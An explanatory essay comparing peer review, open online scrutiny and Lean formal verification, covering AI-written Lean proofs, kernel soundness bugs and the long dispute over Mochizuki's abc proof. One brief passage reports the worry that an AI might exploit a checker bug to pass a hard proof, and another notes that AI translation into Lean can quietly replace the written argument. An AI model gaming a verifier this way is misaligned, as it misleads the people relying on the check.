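The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. The referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* could not fully certify Thomas Hales's proof of it, but the journal published the proof anyway. According to *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied*, the proof involved too much software for people to verify, so Hales started a project to rewrite it in a form a computer could check. The project eventually succeeded, and Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the effort at about 20 years of human work and the result at some 500,000 lines. The theorem was true, and the referees' doubts reflected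 how much they could check rather than an error.

The opposite failure, in which journals publish flawed proofs, is easier to find among claims about P and NP. The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger collected dozens of these claims on *The P-versus-NP page*, including several from refereed journals. In 1996 the *SouthWest Journal of Pure and Applied Mathematics*, whose rules required two favorable reviews, published a fast algorithm by Anatoly Plotnikov that, if correct, would prove P = NP. In 2011 Plotnikov posted a claimed proof that P ≠ NP. In 2003 another journal published an argument by da Costa and Doria that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove P ≠ NP. The logician Andreas Blass found an error in it while reviewing it for *Mathematical Reviews*, which prints signed reviews of published work. A third journal published Sergey Gubin's claimed proof of P = NP, which dates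 from the same month as Deolalikar's manuscript, and Romeo Rizzi refuted it the following January.

Woeginger knew of only one paper on his list that had appeared in a refereed journal, that experts had thoroughly verified and that the field accepted. In it, Mihalis Yannakakis proved that one popular way of trying to show P = NP can never work, but he did not claim to settle whether P = NP.

We cannot infer how often referees fail from a list of bad proofs of one famous statement, and some of these journals were obscure. But a reader who knows only that a paper passed refereeing cannot tell whether the referee spent a summer checking it, as Katz did, or only glanced at the introduction.

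### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013. A user writes a statement and then a proof, and Lean breaks the proof into elementary inferences. A small part of the program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each inference follows the rules of Lean's logic. The check fails wherever a step is missing, so the author cannot skip one by writing "it is easy to see." Formalizing a disputed proof therefore means trying to fill its gaps instead of arguing about whether they are serious, which is why some mathematicians want to formalize IUT. Proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library that by Hales's count contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

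Until recently people had to do the rewriting by hand, and few proofs were worth the trouble. In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI, Claude, had written in 11 days. Dozens of copies of Claude followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, and a researcher only occasionally told them what to do next. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

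Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who was formalizing the theorem himself, checked the code. His own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him access to a larger one. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he confirmed the result but wrote that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem from it, because he had already been 99.9% sure of the proof. He was excited because it implied that machines could soon check new papers as they appear and flag every result that authors use because it is "known to the experts", the kind of step that a referee is most likely to accept without checking.

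### Whether the program checked the right statement

Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) sets out four questions to ask about any claim that a proof has been checked in Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes them. The first is whether the statement written in Lean says what mathematicians mean by the theorem. A reader must also find out if the code compiles, if the theorem it proves is really the stated one, and if the proof gets through only because of a kernel bug.

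Buzzard illustrates the first with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and is false:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

If someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean for all natural numbers, without requiring them to be positive, the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, although its kernel would reject any attempted proof.

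A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the faulty statement can then be proved. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made such a mistake in stating the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. If the statement requires only that the sum of the primes minus the even number is 0, and not that the two are equal, it can accept 3 and 3 as the primes for 20 or any larger even number. Six checkers correctly passed the proof, because it was valid for the statement they were given.

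Anyone who knows Lean can spot such an error in a short statement, but some statements depend on many definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification in 2026. The statement it proved depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code proved it. That is reasonable, because a wrongly defined group would probably make the classification false, but it is a different kind of evidence from a step-by-step check.

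In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts, about 45% of them with Lean code. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three the next day over a sign error, the kind of slip that Lean's kernel catches. None of the three had Lean code. But having code did not guarantee that Lean had checked a paper's main claim. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and estimates that for around 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem.

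A written proof may be wrong even when the formal statement is right. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under an outside force. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI translating a proof into Lean succeeds once Lean accepts the result, so it can repair or replace an argument along the way. The theorem is then proved, but anyone who wants to build on the written argument still has to check it. Bastounis and colleagues also show that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but a specialist can still compare one statement with its translation.

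Lean is of no use where nobody can write a formal statement in the first place, as with conceptual AI risk arguments.

An author can also weaken a Lean proof by adding an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, or by leaving a step unproved with the keyword "sorry". Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so anyone who checks the list can easily detect either. The Fermat proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

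### Whether the checker itself is sound

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel had failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. Three days after Kumar published the file, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Since any statement follows from a contradiction, somebody could have used the bug to "prove" anything. The developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug.

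Lean's users guard against such bugs by running a proof through a second checker that other people wrote. That failed here too, because a week-old version of the second checker, nanoda, had an unrelated bug and accepted the same file. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that got past a kernel. He works on a rival system, Isabelle, and admits that people have found bugs there as well.

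De Moura replies that the false proof needed two separate bugs in two programs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI to search for more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. This answers much of Paulson's objection, although people had gone looking for these bugs, and Paulson was asking about errors in proofs that people had submitted. The September release notes for Lean (2026) list three such flaws, all found with AI and since fixed.

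Under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, Claude then wrote a new checker, con-leche, and proved that it never accepts a contradiction. The official kernel checked this proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still let a false proof through. Breitner therefore made a second version in another programming language, where the same bug is very unlikely to occur.

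People had also worried that an AI told to prove something difficult might look for a bug to exploit. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports having seen no AI do this unless asked.

### Proofs that nobody has read

The new checkers were ready shortly before they were needed for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, too many for any referee to read.

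A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) used Buzzard's four questions to certify the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it before Alpöge's proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the proved theorem matched Mathlib's statement word for word. Several checkers, including con-leche and its second version, then accepted the proof. The checkers used an exported copy that could not run code, in case the original contained something malicious.

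This was also open scrutiny, but it took only a day because the volunteers didn't need to understand the argument. They divided a few well-defined tasks, and anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the work. In August 2010, by contrast, readers spent much of the week working out what Deolalikar meant.

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft, written by a human for human readers, in which Alessandro Masullo also claimed to prove the hypothesis. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. Alpöge's code proves that the hypothesis is true, but this does not make Masullo's draft a proof of it. The code also does not explain why the hypothesis holds, and mathematicians now have to extract the ideas from it.

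On December 6, 2026, the mathematicians Bhatt and Kollár (2026) posted a Lean proof by an anonymous author in *Resolutions*. The proof is about resolution of singularities, which means replacing a shape that has sharp points or crossings with a closely related smooth one. It covers number systems in which adding 1 to itself some prime number of times gives 0, along with certain mixtures of these and ordinary numbers. The code has about 4.5 million lines and took several days to compile on their computers. An AI used the code to write explanations of some of the results, which were included with the proof. Bhatt and Kollár do not guarantee that these explanations are correct or match the code.

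A referee would have wanted to know who wrote the proof, and many would have been more suspicious of an unknown author's work. The kernel applies the same checks whoever the author is. But mathematicians who want to know what the anonymous author proved have to read the formal statements and definitions themselves, or trust somebody who has.

### Referees, open readers and programs compared

The table sets refereeing and Lean beside the open scrutiny that Deolalikar's paper received.

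| | What it checks | What it misses | Who answers for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referee | Whether the result is new and important, and whether the steps that look difficult or suspicious hold up | Errors in steps that look routine, especially when the author has a good reputation | The editors, for the decision to publish; the author, for any errors. The referee stays anonymous |
| Open reader | Whatever part of the text the reader chooses | Any part that no reader with the right knowledge examines | Each commenter, for his or her own objection. Nobody answers for the parts that drew no comment |
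| Program | Every step from the axioms to the formal statement | A formal statement that does not say what people mean, errors in the written version, and any step that a bug in the checker lets through | The people who vet the statement, run the checkers and publish the result |

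## How the abc proof was published while leading specialists rejected it

People have tried all three kinds of check on Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. Referees approved it, specialists rejected it in a public report and on blogs, and two groups are trying to formalize it in Lean. Nearly all the dispute concerns one step in the third of his four papers, where he derives an inequality, Corollary 3.12, from Theorem 3.11.

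### Five years without a verdict

On August 30, 2012, Mochizuki posted the papers on his own web page at Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) rather than on the site where mathematicians usually post new work. He was a respected number theorist, so people tried to read them. Jordan Ellenberg, a number theorist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote on his blog that it was like reading "a paper from the future, or from outer space".

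Mochizuki declined every invitation to lecture abroad about the proof. According to Scientific American's April 2020 report *Mathematical Proof That Rocked Number Theory Will Be Published*, many mathematicians, including his doctoral supervisor Gerd Faltings, openly criticized him for not trying to explain his ideas more clearly. O'Neil had made a similar complaint within three months of the papers' appearance, and added that other mathematicians have no duty to work out what an author means.

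Mathematicians held workshops on the proof in 2015 and 2016, but the talks did not win acceptance for Mochizuki's ideas, according to *easy as abc* (2022), a post on Lipton's blog. Participants reported partial progress and expected a conclusion to take many more years. Some of Mochizuki's close collaborators said early on that the proof was correct. But in December 2017 the number theorist Brian Conrad wrote that nobody outside "Mochizuki's orbit" would say, even off the record, that they were confident the proof was complete (Quanta Magazine, 2018). Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago said the same month that people were very reluctant to claim there was a problem because they could not point to a definite error. Greiffenhagen's interviewees had described the same situation among referees.

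That month the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun reported that the proof was close to official validation, and a rumor spread that the institute's own journal had accepted it. The journal's editors denied this. Woit wrote on his blog that acceptance would be unprecedented in mathematics, because a respected journal would be vouching for a proof of a famous conjecture that most of the experts who had examined it could not understand.

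### The week in Kyoto

In March 2018 Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Goethe University Frankfurt spent a week at RIMS discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Both visitors work in arithmetic geometry, the proof's field, and Scholze received a Fields Medal that August. Scholze and Stix concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* "that there is no proof". They thought the problem was too severe for small modifications to rescue the strategy. They also recorded where Mochizuki and Hoshi disagreed.

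Scholze and Stix first circulated the report privately. Woit heard about it from several people, but he explains in *abc News* (2018) that he kept quiet to give the mathematicians time to sort it out among themselves. He wrote about it in August, after Ivan Fesenko, a defender of the proof, released his own document. The report and Mochizuki's replies became public in September. Deolalikar's critics had worked mostly in public, but in the abc case the most important objection came from a private conversation with Mochizuki, and blog readers did not see it until about six months later.

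### What Corollary 3.12 compares

Mochizuki does not work directly with three numbers that satisfy a + b = c. He works with elliptic curves, which have cubic equations, and any such triple gives one:

y² = x(x − a)(x + b)

The right-hand side is zero when x is 0, a or −b. The distances between these three points are a, b and c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the points are 0, 1 and −8. Suppose somebody treats two numbers as equal whenever they differ by a multiple of 3. Then 1 and −8 become the same point, because they are 9 apart. With 2 in place of 3, 0 and −8 coincide. Number theorists say that the curve has bad reduction at 2 and 3, which are also the primes in the radical of the triple. (The prime 2 needs special care in general.)

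At each bad prime the curve has a parameter, q. The higher the power of the prime that divides a, b or c, the higher the power that divides q. Adding up the contributions from all the bad primes gives a number h, which is essentially what mathematicians call the height of the curve. The abc conjecture then becomes the claim that the height cannot be much larger than the bad primes allow. A triple with high quality would give a curve with a large height and only a few small bad primes.

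To bound h, Mochizuki chooses another prime, l ≥ 5, and compares two packages of data. The first, which he calls the q-pilot, contains q and has size h. The second, the theta-pilot, contains essentially the powers q^(j²) for j from 1 to (l − 1)/2. If l is 11, j runs from 1 to 5 and the exponents are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. Their average is 11, so the theta-pilot is on average 11 times as large as the q-pilot. In general, the factor is N = l(l + 1)/12.

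Corollary 3.12, together with a calculation in the fourth paper, would show that the two sizes nevertheless agree up to a limited allowance, E:

N × h ≤ h + E

When N is 11, this gives 10h ≤ E, so h is at most a tenth of E. The allowance depends mainly on which primes are bad and hardly at all on how high their powers are, so this is the kind of bound the abc conjecture needs. The algebra is trivial, but it is hard to explain why a package 11 times as large as another should count as nearly the same size.

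Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, illustrates the idea with ordinary whole numbers. Cubing every number preserves multiplication, since 2 × 5 = 10 and 8 × 125 = 1,000, which is 10³. It does not preserve addition, since 2 + 5 = 7, but 8 + 125 = 133 and 7³ = 343. Two separate copies of the whole numbers can then be glued together by matching each number in one copy with its cube in the other, so that 10 is matched with 1,000. This gluing is consistent with multiplication. But the logarithm of 1,000 is three times the logarithm of 10, so the sizes of the glued numbers differ between the two copies.

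Suppose someone could reconstruct the addition of both copies from the data they share, and found that the glued numbers were nearly the same size. Three times a logarithm would then nearly equal the logarithm itself, which is possible only if the logarithm is small. Whole numbers grow without limit, so their logarithms can't all be small, and Mochizuki writes that the problem at first looks "hopelessly intractable" for them. He claims that IUT solves the corresponding problem for elliptic curves.

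In IUT the copies are packages of data about the curve, which Mochizuki calls Hodge theaters. The theta-link glues the theta-pilot of one theater to the q-pilot of the next. Theorem 3.11 gives a "multiradial" algorithm, which uses data shared by both theaters to describe the theta-pilot in a form that makes sense in either. The description is blurred into a range of possibilities, and this blurring is the source of the allowance E. To derive Corollary 3.12, Mochizuki needs the q-pilot to be one of those possibilities. If it is, its size must fall within the range, and the inequality follows.

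### Why Scholze and Stix find the inequality empty

A size is a point on the real number line, and the argument uses many copies of that line. To compare sizes on different copies, one has to specify which points correspond. Scholze later explained on Woit's blog that the proof needs six such identifications, which form a closed loop. Going once around the loop gives a different number from the one at the start.

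Suppose a traveler changes pounds into dollars, dollars into yen and yen back into pounds, at rates that are supposed to preserve value. If she ends up with 11 pounds for each one she started with, at least one exchange did not preserve value. Someone who ignored this could "prove" that a loaf of bread costs 11 times what it costs, by converting its price from pounds to yen through dollars, then comparing that with the price converted directly by reversing the last exchange. Checking the exchanges one at a time does not help, because each may look harmless.

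One can make the identifications consistent by leaving out the factors j². The two packages then have the same size, and the inequality becomes h ≤ h + E, which is true whatever the value of h. Or one can keep the factors and allow enough blurring to cover the discrepancy. When N is 11, E then has to be at least 10h, so the bound h ≤ E/10 is also true whatever the value of h. Scholze and Stix therefore see no consistent reading of the argument that yields a bound on h.

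They reached this conclusion by simplifying the theory. They could find nothing in the argument that depended on keeping the copies of the theaters distinct, so they treated the copies as identical and then tracked the sizes through the simplified theory.

### Why Mochizuki says they left out the theory

Mochizuki (2018), in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)*, answered that Scholze and Stix had supported very strong assertions only with vague doubts and questions, without rigorous proofs or even sketches of proofs. After they revised their report, he replied again in September in *Comments on the Manuscript (2018-08 Version) by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* (2018), complaining that they had left most of his earlier comments unanswered.

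Mochizuki's main objection is that he never identifies the copies in the way Scholze and Stix do. In the example with whole numbers, the gluing works only because the copies are labeled "first copy" and "second copy". Without the labels, gluing each number to its cube would mean that every number equals its own cube, which is false for 2. He thinks Scholze and Stix produced their contradiction in the same way, by erasing labels that the theory needs. In his view, the content of IUT lies in the algorithm that relates two copies whose additions do not match. If the copies are the same, there is nothing for the algorithm to relate, so he would expect the simplified theory to prove nothing.

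Mochizuki is right that Scholze and Stix's contradiction depends on an assumption he rejects. But to get his inequality, he also has to compare sizes that belong to different copies. Readers who accept that the labels matter still want to see how he can do this without going around the loop. Woit, who described his opinion as a non-expert's, wrote in *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof* that Mochizuki did not seem to address the objection effectively. Several experts told *Nature* that much of the mathematical community regarded the matter as settled at that point.

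James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length and published a report on IUT in 2025, offered an analogy in the comments on Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*. A programmer avoids the error message from a faulty line of code by running the left-hand side on one computer and the right-hand side on another. Scholze and Stix run the whole line on one computer, and the message appears at once. Boyd shares their doubts about the proof, and Mochizuki denounced his report. A commenter signing as DL disliked the report for a different reason, thinking it made the dispute look like a question about the philosophy of mathematics when the question was simply whether the proof was correct and complete.

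### The journal's decision

Mochizuki was chief editor of his institute's journal, *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, when it accepted the papers on February 5, 2020. Two of his colleagues at the institute, Masaki Kashiwara and Akio Tamagawa, announced the decision at a press conference in Kyoto on April 3, which Mochizuki did not attend. Kashiwara said that Mochizuki had recused himself from the review and had attended none of the editorial board's meetings about the papers.

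This arrangement broke no rule. Hiraku Nakajima, a former board member, told *Nature*, in a report that *Scientific American* reprinted, that mathematicians commonly publish in journals they edit, as long as they stay out of the review. The European Mathematical Society publishes the journal but does not control its content. Its president, Volker Mehrmann, confirmed that the society's guidelines allow the practice.

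Recusal prevents an author from choosing his own referees or voting on his own paper, but it can leave the decision to colleagues at the same institute, who may care a great deal about whether its most famous result stands. There is no evidence that the editors acted in bad faith. Taylor Dupuy, a mathematician who had spent years studying the papers, thought it possible that five first-rate referees had understood the proof and found it complete. But the reports are confidential, so nobody outside the journal can tell whether that happened.

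The editors' handling of the known objection is harder to defend. Tamagawa said Mochizuki had added some comments about the criticism but changed nothing fundamental. Mehrmann thought that if the editors had "waved away these criticisms" and published without major revisions, it would reflect badly on them and on Mochizuki. Scholze told *Nature* that his judgment had not changed. Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist at the University of California, San Diego, who had worked hard for several years to verify the proof, saw little change in the community's opinion since 2018.

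One mathematician, who asked not to be named, felt sorry for the referees, because a single referee had little chance of understanding a proof that had defeated the best people in the field. That may well be true, but a referee who can't understand a proof can decline to recommend publication. The *Annals of Mathematics* had published Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture despite its referees' doubts, but nobody of Scholze's standing was saying then that a particular step was wrong.

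### Scholze and Dupuy on Woit's blog

On the day of the press conference, Woit published *Latest on abc* (2020), and the comments below it became the most detailed public discussion of the disputed step. Scholze and Dupuy commented under their own names, while several others used initials.

Scholze went further than his report with Stix and wrote that nothing like Mochizuki's approach could work. Mochizuki replaces each curve with its fundamental group, an algebraic object that records how other curves can cover the original. He made his name in anabelian geometry, the study of how much of a curve one can recover from this group. One of his own theorems implies that, for the curves in IUT, the group determines the curve completely. Scholze concluded that replacing the curve with the group cannot add any freedom.

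Scholze also issued a challenge to find a single diagram in Mochizuki's papers that commutes when the copies of the group are kept separate but not when they are treated as the same. The arrows in such a diagram stand for maps, and the diagram commutes if different routes between the same two points give the same result. Scholze said Mochizuki had not been able to show him an example that met the challenge in a week of discussion.

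Scholze wrote that, of these points, only the inconsistent loop indicates an actual mistake. He said the theorem about groups and the missing diagram refute nothing by themselves, but suggest that the machinery adds nothing that could be used to complete the argument another way. He gave one of the blurring steps as a further sign, because he could not see why the proof needed it if the copies contributed nothing, yet without it the theory would give a version of the abc conjecture that is provably too strong.

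The discussion did clear up one precise claim. Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, had recently stated in a preprint that different curves can have the same fundamental group, and that everyone at RIMS knew this. Scholze was alarmed, because he could see how Mochizuki's strategy might have some chance of working if this were true. He emailed Joshi, who consulted Mochizuki and withdrew the claim. On the blog, Dupuy objected that nobody had proved that every curve is determined by its fundamental group. A commenter called W pointed out that this holds for the special type of curve that IUT uses, and another commenter supplied the reference. Joshi then apologized for the mistake in the same thread. The blog exchange took about two days.

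Questions about what Mochizuki meant were much harder to settle, and Dupuy admitted that the work felt "like mind reading at times". A commenter called UF answered the challenge by citing a passage in which Mochizuki claims that treating the copies as the same destroys a symmetry between two parts of the construction. Scholze called this the first real attempt in the thread, but he could not see how making things identical could make them less symmetric. UF suggested that Mochizuki might be using "symmetry" in a technical sense and proposed one. Scholze eventually said he would no longer reply to suggestions about what Mochizuki might have meant.

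Dupuy and Scholze came closest to the central dispute when they discussed the loop. Scholze had said that one could avoid the contradiction by refusing to use one of the six identifications, but that one would have to say which. Dupuy named one. In his reading, Mochizuki never fixes a unit of measurement for the theta-pilot where the theta-link glues it to the q-pilot. This is like one of the traveler's exchange offices having no posted rate, so the loop does not close.

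Scholze replied that this would remove the theta-values from the proof. To form the link, Mochizuki takes a theta-value and its powers and keeps only how they multiply. The result is indistinguishable from the counting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on under addition, whichever theta-value he starts with, so the exponents 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 cannot be recovered from it. The proof has to restore the connection to the theta-values somewhere, and Scholze thought that doing so closes the loop again. Dupuy answered that Mochizuki means to restore it through anabelian geometry, but conceded that he did not understand how.

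In his closing comment, Dupuy took a position between the two camps. He denied that anyone had proved that Mochizuki's method fails. He thought Scholze and Stix had shown that identifying the theaters and also fixing the sizes of both pilots at once implies that l(l + 1)/12 equals 1, which is false for every prime l from 5 up. Mochizuki rejects both assumptions, and Dupuy could not find the second one in Mochizuki's papers.

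But Dupuy did not accept the proof either. He regarded the papers as a program for proving the abc conjecture, and he treated the inequality as a conjecture until he could verify it himself. He, the mathematician Emmanuel Lepage and others had been trying since 2017 to understand how the output of the algorithm compares with the q-pilot, and they were stumped. Mochizuki and Hoshi had patiently tried to explain it to him for a long time. Dupuy's failure to verify the proof is stronger evidence against it because he was willing to defend Mochizuki against his best-known critic and had good reason to use an explanation if he had one.

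Woit collected the blog's mathematical comments into a document, and the journal's editors confirmed receiving it. He reports in *Why the Szpiro Conjecture is Still a Conjecture* (2020) that they decided to publish anyway and apparently did not intend to reveal which answers to Scholze they had considered. The editors therefore received a detailed objection through the blog but did not give a detailed answer.

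### Publication and two opposite reviews

The papers appeared in March 2021. In *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, Woit wrote that the proof's remaining supporters were a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham. Mochizuki marked the publication with a 65-page manuscript about the criticisms, which he had expanded to 140 pages a year later.

The two main databases that print signed reviews of mathematical papers then published conflicting reviews of the proof. Mohamed Saïdi, whom Mochizuki had long cited as someone who understood the proof and vouched for it, wrote the review in *Mathematical Reviews*. He described the step to Corollary 3.12 without mentioning that anyone had objected to it. In zbMATH, Scholze wrote that the argument for the corollary "is not a proof". The editors of *Mathematical Reviews* later added a note directing readers to Scholze's review. Until then, a mathematician from another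 field could have come away thinking that the proof was undisputed or that it had failed, depending on which database the university library subscribed to.

### Joshi's version of the proof

Joshi had meanwhile started building his own theory from one of Mochizuki's ideas. For each prime p there are number systems, the p-adic fields, in which two numbers count as close when a high power of p divides their difference. Each field has a group of symmetries called its Galois group. Two different p-adic fields can have the same Galois group and multiplication but different addition. On Woit's blog in 2020, Joshi described computed examples in which changing the addition alters quantities that matter for bounding the height of an elliptic curve. Scholze found the phenomenon interesting but said it plays no part in Mochizuki's argument.

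Joshi now claims a complete proof. In a May 2025 report, quoted by a commenter under *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, he argued that both sides of the dispute are wrong. He wrote that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete because Mochizuki has no adequate way to show that he has two or more genuinely different versions of the structure he needs. According to Joshi, Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly inferred that different versions cannot exist, and his own work constructs them. In *FAQ about the proof of the abc-conjecture*, Joshi (2025) credits the proof to a series of his papers and one by Mochizuki.

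Mochizuki and Scholze both reject Joshi's argument, and the experts Woit had asked were pessimistic about it. Their opinions do not show where it fails, if it does. Woit left it aside because no expert other than Joshi had worked through the proof, become convinced by it and explained it to others. He hoped that Joshi would submit the papers to a reputable journal, where willing referees would go through them and either find a flaw or vouch for the result. Woit had criticized one journal's decision for years, but he still wanted Joshi's papers refereed because that was the most likely way to get a competent person to read the whole argument.

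### Attempts to settle the step in Lean

Lean might settle the dispute, since its kernel accepts no step on anyone's authority. Timothy Chow, a mathematician who also commented on Boyd's report, pointed out that a complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture would end the main controversy at once, but that no program can show that Mochizuki's argument has a gap nobody can fix. Mochizuki could always say that the people writing the code had misunderstood him. Only a formal disproof of the conjecture itself would rule out that reply, and Chow doubted that anybody believes there is one.

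Chow also saw no sign that anyone on Mochizuki's side wanted to formalize the proof. But soon afterward, Mochizuki's *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) included a section on Lean, and in April 2026 he published an outline of a project with Hoshi and others.

The outline has five stages. Mochizuki wants to begin with the disputed step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, because it has received the most public attention. He would then formalize the proof of Theorem 3.11, the first two papers, the work from 1995 to 2015 that they rely on, and finally the numerical estimates in the fourth paper. In April his group was early in the first stage. It had written what he calls skeletal code for the last part of the disputed step, which starts from an intermediate statement he labels "3.11.5", a name the original papers don't use. The code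 was not yet ready for release.

Mochizuki is interested in Lean more for communication than for verification. He considers the logic of the disputed step simple, and complains that other mathematicians find it inconceivable that the abc inequality could follow from anything so simple. They will not study the papers seriously until they have some confidence in them, and he thinks they cannot gain that confidence without studying the papers. He hopes a precise record in Lean will break this circle.

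The code written so far could not do that. A derivation of Corollary 3.12 from statement 3.11.5 that Lean accepts would show that the corollary is true if the statement is. A critic could still ask whether 3.11.5 is true, and whether the formal objects in the code are the ones in the papers. Mochizuki himself says that the first stage mainly shows that the real interest lies in the second, and that how well the skeletal code communicates depends on how well its readers already understand IUT. A finished formalization would not depend on readers who already understand the theory.

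Project LANA (Lean for ANAbelian Geometry), a separate group, is attempting the same thing from outside. Fumiharu Kato leads the project, which belongs to the mathematics center of ZEN University, an online university in Japan. It began preparations in the fall of 2023 and full-scale work in September 2024. It aims to build a Lean library for anabelian geometry and to test IUT without favoring either side.

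ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarizes the interim report that the project presented on July 17, 2026. Many of the project's members still find the derivation of Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11 unclear in places. The papers calculate the size of the q-pilot in two ways but do not clearly explain why the two calculations are "tautologically equivalent". They also do not clearly explain how one of the algorithm's several possible outputs is identified with the data that the input determines. The project does not rule out a gap in the mathematics, but it has suspended judgment because its members may not have understood the theory deeply enough.

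These are much the same difficulties that had stumped Dupuy and Lepage, at the step that Scholze and Stix had called faulty eight years earlier. The agreement is not fully independent, since everyone in Project LANA knew where the critics had found a problem. But the project talks regularly with Mochizuki, has examined the step with formalization in mind, and would have gained far more attention by confirming the proof than by reporting that it was still stuck. Its finding makes it harder to believe that the critics were confused about something careful readers can easily clear up, though it does not establish that the step is wrong.

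The project plans to sharpen the open questions until it can express them in Lean, and to continue its discussions with Mochizuki. In August 2026 Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reported that the claimed proof still divided the field and that mathematicians were trying to stop the dispute from overshadowing anabelian geometry. No accepted proof of the abc conjecture by another route seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Such a proof, found with or without AI, would make the conjecture a theorem but would not settle whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11.

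## Why one case reached a verdict in two weeks and the other is still disputed

Open scrutiny settled the 2010 proof within two weeks but has not settled Mochizuki's in fourteen years. The journal's failure in 2021 doesn't explain the difference, because open readers had Mochizuki's papers from August 30, 2012, and for years they did little better than the journal. *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (Quanta Magazine, 2018) reports that the proof had been troubling mathematicians for nearly six years by the time Scholze and Stix published their objection in September 2018. Even then, the objection came out of private talks in Kyoto, not open discussion.

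The figure of six years doesn't apply to every error in the papers. By September 26, 2012, less than four weeks after they appeared, Vesselin Dimitrov had found an infinite family of counterexamples to Theorem 1.10 of the fourth paper. nLab's *Mochizuki's proof of abc* reproduces them. Dimitrov assumed two standard conjectures, one of which follows from the abc conjecture. Theorem 1.10 contains numerical estimates about elliptic curves, so a number theorist could compare it with known facts without learning what a Hodge theater is. Mochizuki revised the paper. That November, O'Neil noted that Mochizuki had somehow fixed a mistake at the prime 2, apparently this one, and thought it might be a good sign.

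Readers found an error in the part of Mochizuki's proof that used familiar terms about as quickly as they reached a verdict on Deolalikar's proof, but they needed years to say anything definite about the part that used Mochizuki's own terms.

### Five conditions for a verdict

Readers in 2010 had several advantages that Mochizuki's readers mostly lacked.

| Condition | Deolalikar's proof | Mochizuki's proof |
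|---|---|---|
| Author and readers share definitions | Mostly. P, k-SAT and the logic were standard, and Tao could work out what the one undefined notion had to mean | Only for the final estimates. Few people outside Mochizuki's circle knew the other terms |
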